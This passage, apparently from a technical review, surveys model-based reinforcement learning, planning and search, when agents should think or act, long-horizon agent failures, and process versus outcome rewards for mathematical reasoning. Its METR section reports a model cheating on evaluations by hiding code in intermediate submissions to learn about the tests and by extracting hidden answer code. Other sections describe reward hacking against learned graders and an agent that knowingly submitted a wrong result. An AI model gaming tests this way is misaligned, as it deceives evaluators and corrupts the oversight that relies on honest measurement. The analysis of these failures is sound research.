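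This is a worst case, and many real errors fade. A model that misjudges a robot's position by a centimetre may still correctly predict that the robot will reach the door. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that ε_T is a maximum over every state and action, which is hard to assess in practice. A second version of the lemma instead uses the model's error on its training data, but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

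More recent theory has not removed the dependence on horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change how models are trained instead of looking for a tighter analysis. It proposes a minimax objective, which aims to make the worst case as good as possible.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

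The lemma compares one fixed policy in two worlds, but a planner chooses its policy by searching for the highest predicted value. This search favours plans whose value the model overestimates as well as plans that are good.

Suppose a learned model has a 1% chance, independently for each bad plan, of mistakenly ranking it above every good one. A planner that picks the model's top-ranked plan then has a 1% chance of choosing a bad one if it considers one bad plan, 63% if it considers 100, and more than 99.99% if it considers 1,000. In this example, more deliberation makes the result worse even though the model has not changed.

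Lobel and Parr show that the loss from optimising in the wrong model is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. The model can undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one the planner picks. New plans also tend to lead to states that are rare in the training data, where the model has had little chance to learn.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes this exploitation of model errors as a known difficulty and a reason a policy can do much better in the model than in reality. A common defence is to train several models on different samples of the data. An error in one model is then less likely to appear in the others, so a plan that depends on it looks worse overall.

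### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' main remedy is to keep the imagined sequences, or rollouts, short. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), stores the real states the system has visited. It repeatedly picks one of these at random, runs the model forward k steps from there, and uses the imagined steps to train a policy. Because each rollout starts from a real state, a task can last 1,000 steps without the model having to predict more than a few in a row.

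Their error bound is much lower for short rollouts than for full ones. Let ε be the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step, with rewards of at most 1, and ignore for now any change in the policy since it collected the data. The gap between real and predicted returns is then at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² for full rollouts and 2kε/(1 − γ) for rollouts of k steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 19.8 points out of a possible 100 for full rollouts and 1 point for five-step rollouts.

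A changing policy complicates this, because the stored states come from older versions of it. When Janner and colleagues assumed pessimistically that the model's error rises quickly as the policy changes, the best rollout length was zero, so the model was not worth using. They then measured the rise and found that it was smaller for models trained on more data. If the error is low enough, the bound favours short rollouts. The theory therefore justifies using a model only when combined with measurements of how well the model generalises.

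In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by increasing the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Keeping it at 1 step still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. When they replayed one 450-step hopping sequence 1,000 times in the model, the predictions spread further and further apart and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared.

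MBPO learned much faster than model-free methods. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 steps in the actual environment as a standard model-free method did after 3 million. The policy trained on Hopper scored similarly in the model and in the actual environment, and across the tests the model tended to underestimate actual returns. This is evidence that a policy need not exploit the model's errors if rollouts are short.

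Later work has kept the basic idea. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes learned models as often accurate over short horizons but unreliable over long ones. It reports that once a model is trusted enough, training often uses about 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one, but that real steps are still needed to correct the model's bias.

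### MuZero

A model that predicts everything will use some of its capacity on details that don't matter for choosing an action. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained their program MuZero to predict only the reward, the value and the move probabilities. It converts the current board or screen into a list of internal numbers and updates them for each imagined move. These numbers don't have to correspond to a real position. The tree search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's, and it restarts from the actual board or screen after every real move.

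In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero without being given the rules. It also matched AlphaZero, which searches using the exact rules, when both had up to ten seconds per move. MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, so its learned model was apparently accurate enough for searches up to a hundred times longer.

In the Atari video games, by contrast, performance rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model. The screen also lacks some of the information needed for accurate prediction. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, recent frames don't show exactly when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

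MuZero's plans are harder to check than AlphaZero's. An evaluator can replay a line that AlphaZero considered and see whether the position was really winning. MuZero's imagined positions are internal numbers, so an evaluator can compare the predicted rewards and values with what happens but can't look at the board. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct what it would observe. It was slightly more accurate and behaved in much the same way, so making the steps readable may not hurt performance much.

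### What planning contributes in training and in play

Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search in MuZero by switching them off one at a time in eight tasks, including Go, video games and simulated robots. They scored an untrained network as 0% and the full program as 100%. A version that searched only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and used no other search, had a median score of 46.7%. Using full search for the targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7%. Doing both gave 90.3%, even though the trained program then played without any search.

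A system that planned during training but only reacted during play could therefore get most of the benefit of planning. Search during play added the remaining tenth or so. It was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum, but made little difference in most other tasks. This variation is one reason to build agents that learn when to plan and when to react.

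Deep search was often unnecessary. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Go. Extra search sometimes hurt performance. In a test that did not include Go, the trained agents ran 625 simulations per move, many times more than in training, and the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have compounded.

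Model errors were only part of the problem. When Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained agents the true simulator in place of the learned model, performance typically improved by only about two percentage points. They then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn instead of following the network's suggestions. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, searching all five possible first moves and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than playing the network's first choice.

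The simulated moves were exact, so the errors had to come from the network's values. The network had learned mostly from positions that arise in sensible play, and its values for positions reached by odd moves were often wrong. Breadth-first search visited those positions too and chose the highest value it found, so it exploited the network's errors much as other planners exploit errors in a bad model. In ordinary tree search, the term U keeps the program mostly among moves to which the network assigns high probability, where its values are more accurate.

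In tests on a simplified Pac-Man with unfamiliar mazes, performance with the learned model began to fall after 125 simulations per move. With the true simulator, performance held up for longer, but it was also falling by 3,125 simulations because the values and move probabilities were still imperfect. Even with the simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes would have done.

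Internal steps are therefore only as reliable as the model or evaluator that checks them, and a longer search can reach states where neither is accurate. For written reasoning, a formal proof checker can replace the exact rules by rejecting any invalid step. It does not measure whether a valid step is useful, so a system searching for a proof still needs something like AlphaGo Zero's value estimate to decide which steps to pursue.

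## Agents that choose when to think and when to act

A robot playing football can't stop the game to plan, because the ball keeps moving. *Reactive Deliberation* (Sahota, 1994) describes a robot controller for this kind of problem, with two parts that run at the same time. An executor carries out one action at a time, such as following a path, and adjusts it continuously. A deliberator contains several modules with different goals, such as shooting or defending. Each module plans an action in detail and submits a bid estimating how useful that action would be, and the robot takes the action with the highest bid.

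Sahota tested the design on radio-controlled cars in one-on-one, ten-minute games. The full controller compared alternatives constantly and could interrupt an action partway. A second version reconsidered only when an action finished or timed out, and a third switched between attack and defence on a timer. The full controller beat the second version 7–4 and the third 11–1. Sahota concluded that a robot has to reassess its goals about as fast as its surroundings change.

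The 7–4 game is the most interesting because both controllers deliberated and differed only in when they made decisions. The result is weak evidence, though. If each of the 11 goals had been equally likely to go to either side, the full controller would still have scored at least seven about 27% of the time. The timer version once beat an identical copy of itself 8–2. Sahota also designed and ran the experiment alone, and asked for a more independent test.

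### Learning when to plan

Sahota tuned the bids by hand, whereas *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) trains a meta-policy to choose between reacting and planning. The reactive policy consists of neural networks that map the current state directly to an action. It learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks and may do badly on the other half. The planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm for finding the shortest path to a goal. At each decision, the meta-policy chooses either a single reactive action or a short, medium or long plan. If it chooses a plan, the agent carries out the whole plan open-loop, meaning it doesn't adjust to new observations along the way.

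The agent tries to reach a goal in as little time as possible. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes αk units, with α normally set to 0.5. A ten-step plan therefore takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out, so planning saves time if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far. In general, planning saves time if the reactive policy would need more than (1 + α)k steps.

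The meta-policy can't know in advance how well the reactive policy will do, so it relies partly on an uncertainty score. The reactive policy has four networks, which tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. When actions are continuous, such as movements of a robot arm, the score is the variance of the four proposed actions, added up over the components of the movement. When there is a fixed list of moves, the agent averages the four networks' probabilities to get P̄(j) for each move j and computes the entropy,

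u(s) = −Σ P̄(j) log P̄(j).

If all four networks put all their probability on the same move, u is 0. If two put it all on "left" and two on "right", u is about 0.69. It is also about 0.69 if every network splits its probability evenly between the two moves, so this version of the score doesn't distinguish disagreement between networks from uncertainty within each one.

The meta-policy also receives the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, and the same information from its last few decisions. Labiosa and Hanna left out the raw state because including it would make the meta-policy less reliable in unfamiliar states too.

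They tested the method in five simulated environments. The times below cover both planning and acting, averaged over 300 test episodes for each of 30 training runs.

| Environment | Task | Meta-policy | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | Push three boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| DoorKey | Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 24% |
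| Fetch | Move a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | Find the way through a grid | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation | Move freely past obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 20% |

The meta-policy was fastest in every environment, but in DoorKey and Navigation, always using a single plan length was nearly as fast. In Box Push, an agent that always made short plans took 306 units of time, more than twice as long as one that always reacted. Its five-step search is usually too shallow to find the long sequences this puzzle needs, and a box pushed into the wrong corner may be stuck permanently.

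Removing the uncertainty score raised the average time over the five environments from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing the history raised it to 43.5. Most of the increase was in Box Push. In the other environments, the agent could apparently often detect from its recent progress whether the reactive policy was performing poorly.

Labiosa and Hanna then varied the conditions one at a time:

- Competence. As they raised the share of tasks that the reactive policy had trained on, the share of reactive choices rose roughly in step. When it had trained on all of them, the meta-policy always reacted.
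- Delay. As planning became slower, the meta-policy planned less. It sometimes reacted even in unfamiliar states, because the time saved outweighed the clumsier moves. The mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same, so it had learned when to plan but not how far ahead.
- Randomness. With no noise in the actions, about 45% of choices were reactive. A low level of noise, which in the grid environments meant a 10% chance of a random move, raised this to about 70% and cut long plans from roughly 20% of choices to 5%. With more noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again.

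The effect of randomness probably comes more from running the plan open loop, without checking the state after each move, than from planning itself. After one random move, the rest of a fixed plan starts from the wrong place. An agent that could interrupt its plan, like Sahota's robot, might have kept more of the benefit of looking ahead. Labiosa and Hanna suggest such an agent as future work.

In a further experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves. In all three environments tested, the meta-policy gradually stopped planning because the reactive policy had become good enough. As in AlphaGo Zero, deliberation produced training data for a faster policy. The meta-policy called the planner mainly where the reactive policy was weak, so the data covered situations where that policy needed to improve.

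The planner in these experiments is near-optimal by design because it searches an accurate model of the world. Apart from noise and limited depth, its main drawback is the time it takes. If half of its plans failed and made no progress, a ten-step advance would take 30 units of time on average instead of 15, and reacting would often be quicker. Even this estimate assumes that the agent notices each failure and tries again.

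Labiosa and Hanna describe the choice between a quick answer and a chain of thought as similar in structure to an agent's choice between acting and thinking. The drawbacks are similar, but written reasoning isn't guaranteed to be near-optimal. A meta-policy for a language model would need to estimate how reliable both the model's reasoning and its quick answers are, and it would seldom have anything as informative as the distance to the goal.

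### Software agents that reason instead of looking

A language model fixing a bug can run a test or reason about what the test would show. Running the test takes time and fills up the model's limited context, but the result comes from outside the model. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice the reasoning-action dilemma and defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

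"The Danger of Overthinking" studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an agent must resolve by reading and editing code. It looked for three patterns in the records of the agents' attempts. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first worked. In "premature disengagement", it stops because it has predicted the outcome without checking it.

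Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each record and scored it from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3 meant appropriate use of the environment, and scores of 8 or more meant complete detachment from its feedback. The judge had no information on whether the attempt had succeeded. Four experts scored 20 records by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. The results section reports 3,908 scored attempts, though the abstract gives 4,018.

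Models with higher scores resolved fewer issues. A one-point increase in score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. The average score was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for the others.

These are correlations, and a less capable model may both overthink more and solve fewer issues. Smaller models in the same family had higher overthinking scores, which gives this explanation some support. Failure could also cause overthinking. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models may fall back on reasoning after repeated failures. The judge wasn't given the final result, but the material it scored could still show that an attempt was going badly.

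The overthinking score also doesn't measure how much a model thinks. OpenAI's o1 averaged a slightly lower score at high reasoning effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8), and it resolved more issues (29.1% against 21.0%). However, the judge had less evidence for o1, because OpenAI hides its chain of thought and the records contain only its visible behaviour. DeepSeek's full-sized R1, a reasoning model, scored about the same as the company's non-reasoning model, V3. An agent can apparently reason at length and still check its work.

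Comparing attempts by the same model on the same issue is more informative, because differences between models or issues can't explain the result. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3% and cost $800 for the whole benchmark, compared with $1,400 for one run at high effort. With three attempts, the success rate reached 30.3% for $1,200. The score may still reflect signs of failure rather than its cause, since an agent that has run out of ideas is more likely to give up early.

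Changing the interface had a larger effect. When o1 at high effort could call tools through a built-in function-calling format, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its score fell from 2.4 to 1.05. But on a separate benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the same change raised its result only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues conclude that function calling can't account for the whole improvement.

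### More steps or longer thoughts

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, ran a more direct test by giving one agent extra tokens and varying how it used them. The agent, Gemma 3 12B, is a fairly small open model from Google, and it was tested on 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Writing a short chain of thought before each action, instead of choosing the action directly, raised the share of tasks it completed from 14.8% to 23.8%.

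Shen and colleagues then tried three ways of spending more:

- They asked the agent to think again after it had declared a task finished, and it could then carry on using the site. Success rose to at least 28%.
- They made it think again, up to four times, before each action. Success levelled off at about 26%.
- They sampled three, five or seven candidate actions at each step and took the most common. This cost the most and helped the least.

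They attribute the difference to new information, which an extra step on a website can reveal, whereas longer thinking only reorganises what the agent already has. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new information. In one of their examples, the agent found the right address displayed on a page and stopped. When prompted, it reread the task and worked out that it was supposed to change the address. The page had provided nothing new, though the agent still needed to be able to act on the correction.

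The sample is also small. Each task accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between 26% and 28% is little more than one task. Repeated prompts to recheck also sometimes led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Training an agent to interact for longer was harder than prompting it to do so. Shen and colleagues let the model attempt tasks, kept the successful attempts, and trained it to imitate every action in them. Because the reward depended only on the outcome, a pointless click in a successful attempt got as much credit as the click that solved the task. Agents limited to 20 steps at first learned to go back or try random links, because successful attempts had included such actions. Agents limited to 5 steps learned quickly but stopped too early, even when they had more time.

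The agent saw a new page after every action but received a training signal only at the end of the task. Seeing the result of each action gives an agent the chance to correct its errors, but it does not solve credit assignment.

Their solution, TTI (test-time interaction), starts with a limit of 10 steps and raises it to 30 during training. They compared it with fixed limits on the full WebArena benchmark and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

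| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

After training with a fixed limit of 30 steps, the agent did worse on WebVoyager than it had before training because it explored aimlessly. When the limit rose during training, the agent learned to take more steps and write less before each one. A larger model judged which attempts had succeeded, and this imperfect training signal agreed with WebArena's official checker 88.9% of the time.

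More interaction didn't help everywhere. On Amazon and GitHub, the agent trained with the rising limit sometimes ran outside searches instead of using the site's filters, and picked up distracting information. In another case, it had to find a code repository created in 2022 but found one from 2021, wrote that the repository didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at such steps could help, so the best balance between thinking and acting probably varies within a single task.

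### Where long tasks go wrong

An agent that ignores one observation in a short task may still recover, but a longer task gives it more chances to lose track. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way to find where agents fail, either by adding necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed click doesn't make the task longer. The tests covered websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with more than 700 tasks and 3,100 attempts.

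Success fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating system and database tasks, while success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. If the chance of error were the same at every step, the decline would be smoother. With 99% reliability per step, for example, success would be 90% after 10 steps, 82% after 20 and 67% after 40. A sudden drop suggests that errors become more likely as a task goes on, but it could also occur if each increase in difficulty adds several steps at once.

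Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. Four concern what happens as the agent works: misreading the environment, misreading the instructions, planning badly, and building on earlier mistakes. These four made up 72.5% of failures. The other three were false assumptions, limited memory, and forgetting constraints that were still in the context.

In several of their examples, the agent received feedback but didn't correct its error. In one, an operating system rejected a command, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. In another case, the environment gave no warning. A database agent built a table without filtering out deleted records, then reused it in every later analysis. Each query ran normally, but all the totals were too high. An agent can therefore observe the result of every action and still compound an error if the observations don't reveal it.

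Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become the main types of failure as tasks get longer. They conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They recommend checking and repairing plans during execution and restating earlier constraints to the agent.

The diagnosis is less certain than the drop in success. A language model assigned the failure categories, and they overlap because forgetting a constraint can cause a bad plan. On 40 test cases, the model's agreement with one human expert was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.61. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so newer agents may well handle longer tasks before they start failing.

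### When feedback measures the wrong thing

Feedback can also mislead an agent if it measures something other than what people want. Software agents can game a test, much as the worker at the nitroglycerin factory cooled the thermometer instead of the nitroglycerin.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. The 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

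METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup. Intermediate submissions normally help an agent find and fix its mistakes, but in one task the model hid code in them to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

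The estimated time horizon depends greatly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each method of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a different problem. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The estimate also depends on METR detecting the cheating, and the wording of the prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats. If cheating counts as success, the estimate includes the model's skill at breaking the test, and the result is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several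 of the long tasks that are most informative, and the top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and they suggest very different models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so this evidence was not fully independent.

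Even a genuine benchmark result may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate the length of real research task an agent can complete, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI, but those data are also limited because staff choose which tasks to hand over.

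METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like these, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

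## Mathematical reasoning trained by answers, steps and proofs

A model is easier to train on competition mathematics than on open-ended work because a computer can check a final answer almost instantly. Developers have used such checks to train models to write out very long reasoning. But checking the answer reveals little about the steps, and attempts to check the steps themselves have had mixed results.

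### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program with fixed rules checks their final answers. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more probable and the others less probable. For coding problems, the program runs tests instead.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version of training by answers in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with a language model that had learned only to predict text and trained it without human-written solutions. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions, the model, named R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics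 competition with numerical answers. Its solutions also became much longer, and it learned to recheck its work and try other approaches.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution with the others for the same question. If solution i out of G earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose there are four solutions and two are correct, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

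The model therefore has to solve some of the problems by chance before it can improve. Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful gains on the AIME when they started from smaller models, which tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partly written solution. This network is usually about as large as the model, and its predictions are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO omits this network, which saves a lot of computation but also removes the estimate of where a solution started to go wrong.

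### The same credit for every token

The log-probability of a whole solution o to a question q is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(o | q) = Σ log π(o_t | q, o_1, …, o_{t−1}).

Apart from some terms that limit how fast the model changes, GRPO raises or lowers this sum in proportion to the solution's advantage. The advantage multiplies every term in the sum equally, so every token gets the same credit or blame.

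Suppose the question is how much change someone gets from £20 after buying four pens at £3 each.

| Solution | First step | Second step | Final answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | Right | +1 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14 | 20 − 14 = 8 | Right | +1 |
| C | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 7 | Wrong | −1 |
| D | 4 × 3 = 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | Wrong | −1 |

Solution B contains two mistakes that cancel out, and training reinforces both. The multiplication in C is right, but training discourages it. Over the group, the correct multiplication gets +1 once and −1 once, for a total of zero, while "4 × 3 = 14" gets +1.

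With more samples, this mostly averages out. Suppose the model multiplies correctly half the time, and reaches the right answer in 90% of cases after a correct multiplication but only 5% after a wrong one. The overall success rate is 47.5%, and in a large group the average advantage is about +0.85 for a correct multiplication and −0.85 for a wrong one. Training therefore favours the correct step even though nobody has labelled it. A single mark per solution can train reasoning thousands of tokens long in this way, provided there are millions of solutions.

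Averaging only helps with steps that affect the answer. A false remark that doesn't affect the result has an average advantage of about zero, so training does little to remove it. Training also reinforces unsound shortcuts that usually lead to the right answer.

### Labelling the steps

The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step separately and usually comes from a process reward model, or step grader. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, and a process reward model as one that estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the steps before it.

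*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate complete human solutions. Another was given five worked examples and then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a grader chose one. Human raters also checked solutions with the right answer for wrong steps.

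| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training on full solutions, and needed at most four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But many more of those correct answers came with faulty reasoning steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but its steps included the statements that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that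 "there are 2 days in a day".

The figures for faulty steps are noisy because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to find an error, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also found that their outcome grader, which was trained on final-answer labels, agreed with human labels for individual steps more often (85% of the time) than with final-answer labels (77%). They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. The result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

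Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems. Their step grader scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Five steps at 0.98 each would score 0.90, but lowering one of them to 0.2 would reduce the score to 0.18.

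The step grader was tested on solutions from a fixed model, which wrote up to 1,860 per problem. Only the final answer of the highest-scoring solution counted. The step grader picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than the outcome grader or majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On more recent exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for voting.

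The two large graders had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison somewhat unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller graders on the same solutions, using labels from the large step grader instead of from people. Step labels worked better at every amount of data tested.

Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers, so the two results seem to conflict. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains the difference. In their data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and the earlier step grader had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems. If nearly every solution to a hard problem contains a mistake, the label "wrong" provides little information. Identifying the first wrong step among ten equally likely candidates adds about 3.3 bits.

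That explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two projects used different models, problems and amounts of labelling. Lightman and colleagues also used their grader only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. This is an easier test for the grader, because the model has had no chance to learn which mistakes the grader fails to detect. Uesato and colleagues trained against both types of grader for up to five rounds, and the share of wrong answers was nearly identical, at 12.9% with the step grader and 12.7% with the outcome grader.

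### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders and tree search

Guo and colleagues tried process rewards early in the development of R1 but gave them up for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels cost too much at a large scale. Finally, they consider reward hacking inevitable, meaning that a model trained against a learned grader will find ways to raise its score without reasoning better. Retraining the grader to counter this takes more computation and complicates training.

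Reward hacking happens because training favors whatever scores highest, including solutions that the grader overrates, just as a planner favors plans that a learned model overrates. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can also raise it by padding its solution with trivially true steps. Multiplying the scores instead favors short solutions, because 20 steps at 0.98 each give a reward of only 0.67, compared with 0.90 for five. A model could then raise its reward by leaving out steps that a reader needs.

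DeepSeek still needed learned graders for qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple rule can measure. In the last stage of training R1, Guo and colleagues used these graders only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

They also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, dividing answers into parts and exploring different continuations. A text has far more possible continuations than a Go position has legal moves, so they capped the number, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value network to judge unfinished answers, and they found it very difficult to train one that kept improving as AlphaGo's had.

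Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't show these methods can't work. They found that step graders ranked finished answers well and guided searches well, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues. But during large-scale training, the benefits were small relative to the extra computation.

### Newer rewards for steps

Later work has partly addressed each of these problems. Automatic methods have made labels cheaper, but the graders trained on them don't always work on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that existing step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in the GSM8K and MATH sets. These graders also did worse than general language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

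*VeriGate* (2026) says that step graders improve credit assignment, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit the graders' systematic errors, a form of reward hacking. It therefore considers these scores a poor choice for the main reward.

A fixed check can also replace the grader's judgement. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model build its solution from components with declared input and output types, and a program checks each step against those declarations. The check needs no step labels, and a persuasive argument can't change its result. But it only catches errors that break a declaration, so a step declared to return a price in pounds could return the wrong price and still pass.

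*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to train a model to check steps using outcome rewards alone. The model assesses a solution in writing and predicts whether its final answer is right, and is rewarded only if the prediction is correct. Accurate assessments of the steps usually lead to better predictions, so training should strengthen step checking. This relies on wrong steps leading to wrong answers. In the pens example, solution B reaches the right answer despite two mistakes, so a model that noticed both and predicted that the answer was wrong would get no reward.

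### Graders for whole proofs

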